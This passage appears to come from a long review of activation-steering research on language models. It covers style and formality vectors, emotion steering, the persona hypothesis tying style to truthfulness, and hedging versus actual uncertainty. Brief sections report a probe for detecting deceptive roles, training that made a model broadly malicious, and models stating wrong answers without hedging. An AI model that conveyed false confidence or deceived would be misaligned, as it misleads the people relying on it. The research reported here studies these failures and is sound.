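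α = min(KL(p ‖ q), 2), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If the only likely openings are "Hello" and "hey", the model might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without steering, and 0.1 and 0.9 with strong steering. The divergence is about 1.76, so the method steers strongly. A few casual words later, the model might already give a casual token a probability of 0.8 without steering, compared with 0.9 with it. The divergence is then about 0.04, so the method almost stops steering.

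In the experiments, the steering strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. Once an answer has begun in a certain style, the model tends to continue in it because of the words already written. Much of the style in a long steered answer may therefore come from the same mechanism as prompting. The same would apply to any change in hedging or sourcing. If a steered answer became careless halfway through, the cause could be its own casual opening rather than the vector.

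The method also worked for two properties at once. When Scalena and colleagues used sample answers in the prompt to ask for informal text in another language, the model usually wrote in the right language but not informally. Steering achieved both, and in most cases the dynamic version gave the best balance between control and fluency.

### Human ratings of steered text

Automatic scores don't show whether people perceive the change. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested this with 190 English speakers in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. The study comes from the same laboratory as Konen's and covers only emotional styles, not formality or genre.

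They steered a version of Llama 3 8B toward six emotions at eight strengths, from λ = 0 to λ = 0.35, adding the vectors at every layer. Each participant read the answers to one of 19 prompts in random order and rated each text from 0 to 7 for comprehensibility and for the strength of all six emotions. The table gives the average rating of the emotion the vector was meant to produce.

| Target emotion | No steering | λ = 0.35 |
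|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Five of the six emotions became clearly stronger. But the texts began to lose clarity at a steering strength of around λ = 0.15, well below the strengths at which disgust and fear reached their highest ratings. Joy peaked at 4.63 with λ = 0.30 and fell at higher strengths. The team left out strengths above 0.35 because the text in preliminary trials often became incoherent.

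The study's headline effect sizes, 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, measure the effect of which emotion the vector targeted. They are partial η² values, which give the share of variation in the ratings associated with one factor after excluding the variation explained by the others. Steering strength had smaller effects, 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear. These strength effects are averages over all six target emotions, including ones such as joy that should not make a text express more disgust, so they understate the effect of a disgust vector on disgust ratings. Strength had its largest effect, 0.488, on comprehensibility.

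Human raters also found that texts steered toward anger seemed more disgusted and sadder as well as angrier, and that texts steered toward fear seemed sadder. The automatic classifier detected the disgust in the angry texts, but its scores for other non-target emotions mostly stayed level or fell. For the target emotion, the classifier's average scores followed the human averages closely, with a mean correlation of 0.776. A classifier can therefore measure the intended change fairly well and still miss some unintended ones.

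The breaking point of 0.15 does not apply to other set-ups. Konen and colleagues got readable text at strengths near 1, but they steered only three layers, while Diallo and colleagues steered every layer. Vectors also differ in length.

### Tone and genre

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) compared far more styles, using 36 vectors on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They had each model answer everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, under instructions either to use a style or to avoid it. They computed each vector by subtracting the mean activations for the "avoid" answers from those for the "use" answers. They then searched for the layer and strength that produced the most of each style while keeping an LLM judge's coherence score at 75 out of 100 or higher.

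Six styles were among the ten most effective on both models, and six were among the ten least effective on both.

| Among the ten most effective on both models | Among the ten least effective on both models |
|---|---|
| Formal tone | Screenplay |
| Informal tone | Tweet style |
| Bullet points | Rhyme |
| Step-by-step structure | Question-and-answer structure |
| Rhetorical questions | Third-person perspective |
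| Capitals for emphasis | Conditional expressions |

The success with informal tone is better evidence that steering changes the text. Subbiah and colleagues ranked styles by how strongly the steered text showed them, without subtracting how strongly the unsteered text did. This favors formal and structured styles over casual prose, because chat models already answer in a fairly formal tone, often with lists and steps.

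The researchers suggest that steering works best for styles that resemble a model's usual output and affect the whole text. Formality can show in almost any sentence, but a screenplay needs a scene heading in one place, a character's name in another and dialogue after that. Steering adds the same vector at every token, so it has no obvious way to put these parts in order. Bullet points and numbered steps also steer well even though they are structural, so the difference isn't simply between tone and structure.

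The evidence on genres is also thin. Screenplay and tweet style did badly on both models, but podcast, old-time radio and children's-book style are on neither model's list of poor performers. Tweet style did considerably better when the team moved from everyday questions to summaries and emails. The team used it to summarize forum posts, which may have helped because summaries are already short. The two settings also used different judges, which could account for some of the improvement.

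One could try to build a genre by combining parts that steer well individually. Subbiah and colleagues tested combinations, though not for this purpose. With two vectors at once, the average score for the two styles fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. With four, most methods produced no measurable trace of the requested styles. Some methods kept the text coherent but weakened the styles.

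Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As steering strength increased, the intended trait typically grew, peaked and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Steering produced personality traits about as well as prompting did, scoring 90.8 against 87.9. It did worse than prompting on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1) and on stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge that a complex identity requires.

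Bas and Novak had mixed results for formatting. Steering worked well for double spacing, but for writing in capitals it often did worse than a prompt. Subbiah and colleagues succeeded with capitals, but they only wanted a few emphatic words. Across all of Bas and Novak's steered outputs, relevance averaged 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. Bas and Novak steered only layer 15, and steering a different layer might have lowered these scores less.

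Genres resemble these identities in some ways. To write a screenplay or a research article, a model has to know the genre's conventions and apply the right one at the right moment. If so, a research-article vector would probably produce the article's tone more readily than its structure or citation habits. None of these studies tested that directly.

The best results for formality come from Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*. To find a steering vector, they trained two small add-ons to the model, one on formal text and one on informal text. They then ran the same text through the model with and without an add-on and recorded the difference in activations. Using the same text largely cancelled out the effect of its subject matter. After removing noise, they added the resulting vector at layers 18 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

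An LLM judge rated the formality of the outputs 8.61 out of 10 when the model was steered toward formal text and 2.22 when it was steered toward informal text. Fluency scores were 8.66 and 7.73, respectively. Steering with an ordinary difference of means, averaged over tokens, gave formality scores of 6.83 and 2.30, so the new method helped mainly at the formal end.

Wang and colleagues also trained a vector for conceptual complexity on simple and advanced explanations, and steered it together with formality. Steering toward either property also raised the other. They attribute this to a natural link between advanced ideas and formal language. So even a vector designed to exclude content can change which ideas an answer contains.

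### Two unrelated directions for one style

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that each style has exactly one direction, such as "the formality direction". In the study, Qwen3-4B wrote abstracts of machine-learning papers from bulleted outlines, in the style of a particular researcher, with three of that researcher's abstracts as a guide.

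The steering vectors came from two methods. The first took the model's mean activation on the author's abstracts and subtracted its mean activation on its own neutral abstracts of the same papers. The second used a separate network that read the three sample abstracts and output a vector directly. This network was trained so that the steered model would reproduce authors' real abstracts, and its training did not require its vectors to match those from the first method.

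A classifier then tried to identify the author of each generated abstract from among 203 candidates.

| Abstracts | Correct author identified |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.5% |
| No style guidance | 31.0% |
| Steered with the difference of means | 34.5% |
| Steered with the predicted vector | 35.0% |
| The authors' real abstracts | 53.2% |

The two kinds of vector did almost equally well, though they were nearly at right angles. Their average cosine similarity was −0.03, −0.05 and −0.04 at the three layers the team compared, about the same as for two unrelated vectors.

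Two vectors at right angles can have the same effect on style. Suppose later layers compute formality as the sum of two coordinates, h₁ + h₂. Adding either (2, 0) or (0, 2) to an activation then raises formality by 2. If hedging increases with h₂ and doesn't depend on h₁, the first vector leaves hedging unchanged and the second increases it. Two vectors could therefore produce the same style but affect norms differently, and a test of style alone could not distinguish them.

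But the measured effect is small. The baseline is high, at 31.0%, because authors return to the same topics, so the classifier can often guess the author from the subject matter. Out of 203 abstracts, steering raised the number correctly attributed by seven with one vector and eight with the other. On 328 authors that neither the classifier nor the network had seen, the vectors beat the baseline by 11 and 18 abstracts, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may push the text toward human writing in general rather than toward one author, and they did not run the control that would distinguish these possibilities.

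The experiment also shows that accuracy depends heavily on which layers a vector is added to. In a preliminary test, adding the difference of means at layers 18 to 20 gave 36.0% accuracy, while adding it at all 36 layers gave 2.5%. Each addition was about a third as long as the activation it changed, and the additions probably accumulated until later layers received activations unlike any in training. The predicted vectors worked at all 36 layers, perhaps because the network could learn a suitable size for each one.

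Research outside the study of style gives stronger evidence that a direction need not be unique. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using vectors built with seven kinds of prompt. The cosine similarity between vectors built with different kinds of prompt for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt was clearly better than the rest.

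### Why a good probe can steer badly

A direction that accurately separates two classes of activations may have little effect when added to the model. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They studied which instruction a model follows when the developer's instructions, given before the conversation, conflict with the user's. For example, one might ask for past tense and the other for present tense. Some of these conflicts concern style or format, but the direction they looked for represents which instruction the model follows rather than a style.

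When instructions conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B nearly always followed the user's. Yet a probe of its activations just before it answered predicted which instruction it would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only which instructions conflicted, how they were phrased and who gave each one reached 0.80, so the activations contained much more information than those details.

The team then steered the model toward the developer's side on four of the conflicts. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2% of usable answers. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this rate to only 15.6%. The team also trained a separate probe for each conflict, and steering with the average of the four directions raised the rate to 53.0%. None of the four directions worked nearly as well alone.

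The best direction for detecting a feature may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation equals formality plus text length, and the second equals length alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives formality, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the activation would make the text more formal, but it would also lower the second coordinate, as if the text had become shorter. Adding (1, 0) would change formality alone. A good probe often uses some coordinates only to correct others, and these corrections become errors when the probe's weights are added to the activation. The best-separating direction included a correction of this kind, which may partly explain the weak result. It cannot be the full explanation, because the four directions that worked when averaged were also probes.

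Balp-Straffon and colleagues counted only usable text when scoring. With one setting, the model appeared to follow the developer 27.6% of the time, but 98.3% of those outputs were stuck in repetition. A similar problem could affect any study that measures style by counting words.

### Unreliable steering

Steering can improve results on average and still fail in many individual cases. In Braun and colleagues' 36 datasets, it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliably steered behaviour to 50% for the least.

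They traced much of this variation to the examples used to build each vector. A difference of means averages the differences between pairs of contrasting examples, and if those differences point in different directions, the average may represent none of them well. For example, if one pair differs by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 0.4), the average is (0, 0.2), which is short and at right angles to the first difference. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets whose differences aligned more closely with the average. It was also more dependable when the activations for the two sets of examples overlapped less along the vector.

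Bas and Novak seem to contradict this, as they found no correlation between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). But they measured the distance between the positive and negative averages without allowing for the spread around each, and two groups with distant averages can still overlap heavily. The studies also used different tasks, so Braun and colleagues' finding on multiple-choice questions may not extend to free text.

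If it does extend, it might explain why some styles steer badly. A sentence can become formal by losing a contraction, replacing "kids" with "children", or gaining a polite opening. These changes evidently have enough in common for formality to steer well. The differences between a screenplay and ordinary prose may have less in common, because a scene heading and a line of dialogue depart from prose in different ways. This explanation is a guess, because Subbiah and colleagues did not measure the alignment of their examples.

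*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, gives a more general explanation of why steering is unreliable. A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount in the same direction, so it can't reproduce a behaviour that the model represents in a more complicated way, for example differently in different contexts.

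There is evidence of such a mixture for style. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, made separate vectors for aspects of one author's style, including tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. The vectors shared a common component, but the rest of their components often conflicted. For example, if the tone vector is (3, 1) and the structure vector is (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), which keeps only the shared component. Combining the vectors with more weight on large, consistent components improved the match to authors' styles. Tone and vocabulary were easy to isolate, but attempts to vary only structure or perspective tended to change other aspects too.

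### What successful steering proves

If adding a direction to a model's activations makes its text more formal, and adding random directions does not, then that direction is sufficient to change the style. This is a causal result, which a probe alone cannot establish. But it does not show that the model ordinarily uses this direction when it writes formally.

To test whether the model normally uses the direction to write formally, a researcher could prompt it to write a letter to a judge, remove the direction from its activations, and see whether the letter becomes less formal. This test could miss a direction that the model does normally use. If several directions can produce formality, the model might compensate with another one, and the letter would stay formal.

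Steering alone doesn't establish how the model ordinarily connects style with norms. If adding a vector makes text formal but no more careful, the model's ordinary representation of formal writing might still include care about evidence, and the vector might have bypassed it. A vector that also made the text more cautious would show that formality and caution can increase together under steering, not that the model links them whenever it writes formally.

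Most of these studies could not have detected either outcome, because they measured little apart from the intended style and the quality of the text.

| Study | What it steered | Measures besides the target style and fluency or coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Konen and colleagues | Sentiment, emotion | None |
| Scalena and colleagues | Formality, language, safety | None |
| Diallo and colleagues | Emotion | Emotions other than the target |
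| Subbiah and colleagues | 36 writing preferences | None |
| Bas and Novak | 50 behaviours | Relevance to the question |
| Wang and colleagues | Formality, complexity, toxicity | Relevance; suitability of tone; scientific accuracy, for complexity only |
| Tran and colleagues | Authors' styles | Preservation of meaning; copying; length |
| Popp and colleagues | Authors' styles | Staying on topic |

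In testing their slang features, Kialy and colleagues also checked the language of the completions, and found that more of them switched language when the model was steered toward informality.

The accuracy score in *Causal-Steer* comes closest to a test of norms. It was lower for answers steered toward simplicity than for those steered toward complexity. Wang and colleagues write that formality steering also preserved scientific accuracy, but the scores they list for formality cover only tone, relevance and fluency.

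Measures of meaning and topic are too coarse to detect changes in how strongly a text states its claims. Tran and colleagues asked the model to rewrite an existing text and used automatic similarity scores to compare the meaning of the two versions. Popp and colleagues had a judge decide whether an abstract and an introduction came from the same paper. If steering changed "may reduce the error" to "reduces the error", the abstract would still be on topic, and its similarity score would probably barely change.

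## Why might a model link a style to norms about evidence and accuracy?

Language models learn from text by many authors, some more reliable than others. If the reliable ones also tend to write formally, a model could learn to associate formality with accuracy, and steering it toward formality might also make its text more accurate. This idea rests mainly on two studies, from 2023 and 2024. Both relied on training and neither steered a formality direction, so they provide only indirect evidence about steering.

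### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, asked how a model could separate truth from falsehood when nobody labels its training text as true or false. They start from the authors, whom they call *agents*. Each agent has beliefs and a writing style, and a *persona* is what a group of similar agents has in common:

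agent ~ p(agent | persona), text ~ p(text | agent).

Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that models infer from a text which persona lies behind it, and continue the text to match. Under this hypothesis, models can do this for truthfulness only if truthful agents share features. In their example, the BBC and the New York Times share many beliefs and a formal style. Formality is just one candidate, and they take no position on which features matter.

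Suppose that half of all authors are reliable, and that reliable authors write formally 80% of the time and unreliable ones 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(reliable | formal) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

If reliable authors get a certain kind of fact right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50%, then such a claim is true 79% of the time in a formal text and 59% of the time in an informal one. A model that only imitates its training text would therefore be more accurate after a formal opening. This advantage shrinks when the text contains better evidence about its author, such as a byline or an obvious falsehood.

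Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception. They trained linear probes on the activations for the question alone to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful. The best probe, at layer 17, reached an F1 score of about 65%, modestly better than guessing. They suggest that it detected either the question's style or a false assumption in it. A false assumption need not involve style, since a question that assumes blood type determines personality can be asked in any register.

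Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. An LLM judge rated 39.0% of its answers truthful before training and 74.4% after. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered the figure from 39.0% to 9.8%, and training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it. They argue that the training must have changed which persona the model adopts, because it taught no facts that would help. But the model could also have learned to answer "no", which is often correct on TruthfulQA. On 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, truthful training raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure.

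Testing the second part of the hypothesis requires control over the training data, so small transformers were trained from scratch on invented arithmetic. Every equation began with a token naming its agent, and every operator had a true meaning and a false one. In one condition, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. The data still contained the truth about every operator, but no group of agents was truthful about all of them, so any general signal of truthfulness should disappear.

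The results mostly fit. Probes trained on half the operators and tested on the rest scored higher, and their scores varied less, when the data included a truthful persona. In a related test, the model had seen a new agent tell the truth about three operators and had to predict its answers for a fourth. The model predicted true answers when the data included a truthful persona, but otherwise predicted false ones, apparently copying the most similar agent, which was wrong about that operator.

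Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever agent the equation named. The model seems to have computed both and then selected one. If larger models work this way, changing the persona could change accuracy without changing what the model has learned. The experiment shows that a model can group agents by their consistent truthfulness, but because the equations have no style, it doesn't test whether formality marks that group in real text.

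The broader idea that models learn characters from their training text has since become more widely accepted, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply it to chatbot assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that directions for traits such as rudeness appeared within the first 0.22% of a model's pretraining, and that these early directions could still steer the finished chatbot. They did not measure whether steering toward rudeness changed accuracy.

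### The preference for formal text in learning

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) varied the style of training texts. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. The two sets appeared in texts of different styles. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the texts, then compared the probabilities it gave to plain sentences stating each version.

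Each score below is the percentage of sentences for which the version from the first-named kind of text had the higher probability, so 50 means no preference. The last column averages the scores for the four facts other than birth date.

| Comparison | All five facts | Without birth dates |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9 | 59.9 |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7 | 56.5 |
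| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5 | 55.7 |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1 | 55.0 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| Social media over novel | 50.2 | 49.5 |

The preference is real but modest, and birth dates account for much of it. It also appeared in three other models, with scores for newspaper over social media ranging from 57.2 to 77.3, and it was stronger in the larger models of one family.

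Li and colleagues think that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed conflicting facts about people to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, additional neutral texts mostly confirmed one group's versions. The model then favoured that group's versions for other people too, where nothing else confirmed them. When the two groups had equal support, it showed no preference. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) had reported a similar, small effect with artificial tags that marked statements as reliable or unreliable.

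The same manipulation worked on style. Equal support for newspapers and novels erased the preference for newspapers, and nine-to-one support for novels reversed it. Formality is therefore a cue whose meaning further training can change, and it has no fixed advantage in learning. Li and colleagues showed this only in fine-tuning on synthetic biographies, so their account of how pretraining created the original preference remains a hypothesis.

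### From learning to writing

A model could learn more readily from formal text without being any more careful when it writes formally, just as a student who trusts textbooks more than gossip does not become more accurate by imitating a textbook's prose. Li and colleagues measured which facts the model learned, and their biographies gave it no occasion to hedge or cite anything.

They also repeated the test with sentences in the style of a novel. If a model's style determined whose beliefs it expressed, these sentences should have brought out the facts it had learned from novels. But the newspaper version still had the higher probability 64.8% of the time, almost the same as with plain sentences. This counts against a simple version of the persona hypothesis, although the team scored ready-made sentences rather than having the model write its own.

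Formality may also be poor evidence about an author. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that the same person can write formally at work and casually with friends. If reliable and unreliable authors both write formally half the time, the calculation above gives P(reliable | formal) = 0.5, so formality doesn't help distinguish them.

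Experiments with prompts give no clear sign that formality brings accuracy or caution with it:

- **Formal questions.** *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) put questions to a drug-discovery system in wordings from very formal to very informal, and found no strong evidence that formality affected the answers. There were only 9 to 15 usable questions at each level.
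- **Formal misinformation.** Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, gave models false passages in six styles. Formal, objective passages misled them more on questions that needed one fact, while narrative ones did more damage on questions that needed several. A preference for formal text can thus make answers worse.
- **Sources without style.** Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put conflicting facts in tables, which removed differences in style. The 13 models they tested generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, so models can respond to a source's standing without any help from its prose. Simply repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.
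- **Formality and hedging.** In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), prompts with a neutral context produced text about as formal as prompts with a news or school context, but with noticeably more hedges.

### Truth without style

Evidence from activations also suggests that a model can represent truth without relying on style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built on the persona hypothesis but removed its stylistic cues. They trained small transformers on pairs of simple facts in which both were right or both were random, so knowing that the first was false helped to predict the second. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, a direction emerged that separated true from false sequences, even though nothing in the wording distinguished them.

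Real models show part of this pattern. Llama 3 8B assigned the right answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones, and steering it along a truth direction raised that probability again. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that "certain-false" events shared a news article about twice as often as chance predicts, but that label marks events a report presents as not having happened, so an article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings would count as evidence of clustering.

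Role-play gives a more direct test of whether changing how a model speaks also changes what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and applied a truth probe to claims that were widely believed at the time but are now known to be false. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning the model on in-character answers raised these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended them 14.2% of the time. The direction separating what a character would believe from what he would reject was nearly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003).

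Other kinds of training had larger effects. A more intensive method of character training raised the claims by 0.124, and training that made the model broadly malicious raised falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28. Context may sometimes be enough without training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B's internal ranking of factual and non-factual answers inverted after a conversation about consciousness. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

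Some findings support a closer link between character and honesty. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found a direction that separated honest roles, such as fact checker and archivist, from deceptive ones, such as spin doctor. The direction also helped detect deception in datasets they had not used to find it. But they chose the roles for their honesty or dishonesty, so the result does not show that a formal manner is linked to honesty.

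### Three accounts and what they predict

These findings leave three plausible accounts of what happens when someone steers a model toward formality.

| | Shared representation | Separate representations | Length and elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | More formal | More formal | More formal and longer |
| Hedging | Increases, mainly where the model is likely to be wrong | No change in practice | More hedges in total |
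| Sources | More real, relevant ones | No change in practice | More in total |
| Accuracy | Improves | No change | No change for a given claim |
| Effects when length is fixed | Remain | Only wording changes | Extra hedges and sources vanish |

If style and reliability share a representation, the gains in accuracy should be largest where the model has learned both the truth and a popular misconception, as in the arithmetic experiment. Steering could then change which of the two the model states, but it could not supply a fact the model never learned. Steering toward informality should instead make the model state more misconceptions.

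If the representations are separate, hedging words such as "suggests" and "may" might still become more common, because they are common in research articles. But they would appear as often with correct claims as with doubtful ones.

Under the length account, formal answers contain more hedges and sources because they are longer. If a model hedges once every 50 words, doubling an answer from 100 words to 200 raises the count from two to four without making the model more cautious. Dividing the counts by length helps, but references often come at the end, so a short answer may have none. Asking for the same answer length in every condition is a better control.

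Small differences in length can also affect tests of accuracy. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), small models trained on matched correct and incorrect solutions appeared to favor a consistent false rule slightly, giving the correct answer only 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability. But the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct answer's share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%, close to the 50% that would indicate no preference.

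More than one of these accounts can be true at once. If the formal texts used to build a vector are also more careful than the informal ones, the vector could make it seem that the model represents formality and care together even if it doesn't. The formal and informal versions should therefore make the same claims, with the same degree of certainty and the same sources.

A change in accuracy could also come from the answer's formal opening rather than directly from the vector. An experimenter could rule this out by steering the model on questions with one-word answers and measuring the probability of the right word before the model writes anything.

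## Is hedging only wording, or does it follow what the model knows?

Language models hedge more often when they are wrong than when they are right, but the difference is small. Researchers can steer a model to hedge more or less, much as they can with formality. To make the hedges informative, they have had to measure how uncertain the model is about each question and set the steering strength to match. More hedges in a formal answer would therefore be poor evidence that the model had become more careful.

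### Expressed and semantic uncertainty

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define *expressed uncertainty*, the doubt that an answer's wording conveys to a reader, as

V = 1 − Pr(P | U, C),

where C is the question, U is the answer as worded, P is the claim the answer makes, and Pr is the probability a listener would give that claim after hearing the answer. If the question is which city is the 29th largest in England, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more uncertainty than "Bournemouth", although both make the same claim.

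To estimate V, Ji and colleagues have an LLM judge score an answer's decisiveness from 0 to 1, then subtract that score from 1. The judge reads the question and the answer, paying special attention to hedging words. In the examples it receives, an answer that opens with "I think" scores 0.8, one that opens with "I'm not really sure about this" scores 0.6, and "I don't know" scores 0. The judge rates only the wording and doesn't check whether the answer is right.

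*Semantic uncertainty* is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the same question is sampled repeatedly. Ji and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with one meaning give H = 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10 ≈ 2.30. When they asked a model when McDonald's sold a million burgers, the answers fell into groups of four, three, one, one and one, so

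H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.42.

This measure can group different answers together, as it did when it put 1954 and 1955 in the same group of three burger answers. Semantic uncertainty also measures consistency rather than correctness. When asked to divide a third by a half, a model kept dividing 3 by 0.5 and getting 6, so its entropy was 0 even though the answer was wrong. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times also has an entropy of 0, although its expressed uncertainty is as high as it can be.

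### Ten questions and five hedges

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five wrong. One version hedges two of the wrong answers and three of the right ones. Another hedges exactly the five wrong ones.

| | Scattered hedges | Well-placed hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total hedges | 5 | 5 |
| Share of hedged answers that are wrong | 40% | 100% |
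| Share of unhedged answers that are wrong | 60% | 0% |
| AUC for detecting wrong answers | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Neither counting hedge words nor averaging a judge's ratings of the wording can distinguish these versions. Yet a reader who distrusted hedged answers would avoid every error with one version and do worse than chance with the other.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) ran a similar comparison on people in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and GPT-4.1 chooses and places one that the person cannot see. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept each move. Some saw messages that precisely described the chosen piece. Others saw the same descriptions, but with hedges that the researchers had added to about half of the wrong moves. Another group saw hedges with the same wording, placed wherever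 the model's reported beliefs about the right piece were widely spread.

| Messages | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Hedges placed by the model's reported uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |

Well-placed hedges made people much better at rejecting errors, but hedges based on the model's own reports of uncertainty left them worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than no hedges did. Those reports had an AUC of 0.5 for the moves in this study, so these hedges were no better placed than random ones. Participants were judging recordings, and the comparison with the model's own uncertainty was exploratory, but it suggests that a more cautious manner can do harm when the hedges are in the wrong places.

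### Hedging in ordinary answers

Unsteered models fall between the two versions in the ten-question example, closer to the one with scattered hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without a key detail, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives an AUC of 0.56.

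Removing the detail raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0% of attempted answers. The share of wrong answers that included a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, which could be due to chance. When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they mostly answered as if nothing were missing. The prompt's instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

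Older models show a similar pattern. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, counted hedge words in the answers of Llama 2 chat models. The count separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations sounded and how certain the model was internally.

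Hedge words were more useful for detecting questions that have no answer. Tomani and colleagues used them to detect about half of a set of such questions. One possible reason is that people also hedge when they discuss these questions, so a model could learn to hedge on certain kinds of question partly as a matter of genre, without tracking its own errors.

### A direction for hedging

Ji and colleagues looked for a hedging direction in three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave each model short factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, told it to answer in one sentence and to hedge if it was uncertain, and had a larger Llama model judge the answers. They then computed the difference between the mean activations for the questions with the most and the least uncertain answers, and scaled it to length 1. They took the activations at the last token of the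 question, before the model had written any of its answer.

From the middle layers onward, the two groups of questions formed separate clusters, and the three question sets gave similar directions. Adding the direction while the models wrote made their answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. All three models responded, but Qwen2.5 responded less because its activations are larger in magnitude, so a steering vector of the same size changes them proportionally less. The direction from TriviaQA also changed expressed uncertainty on the other two question sets.

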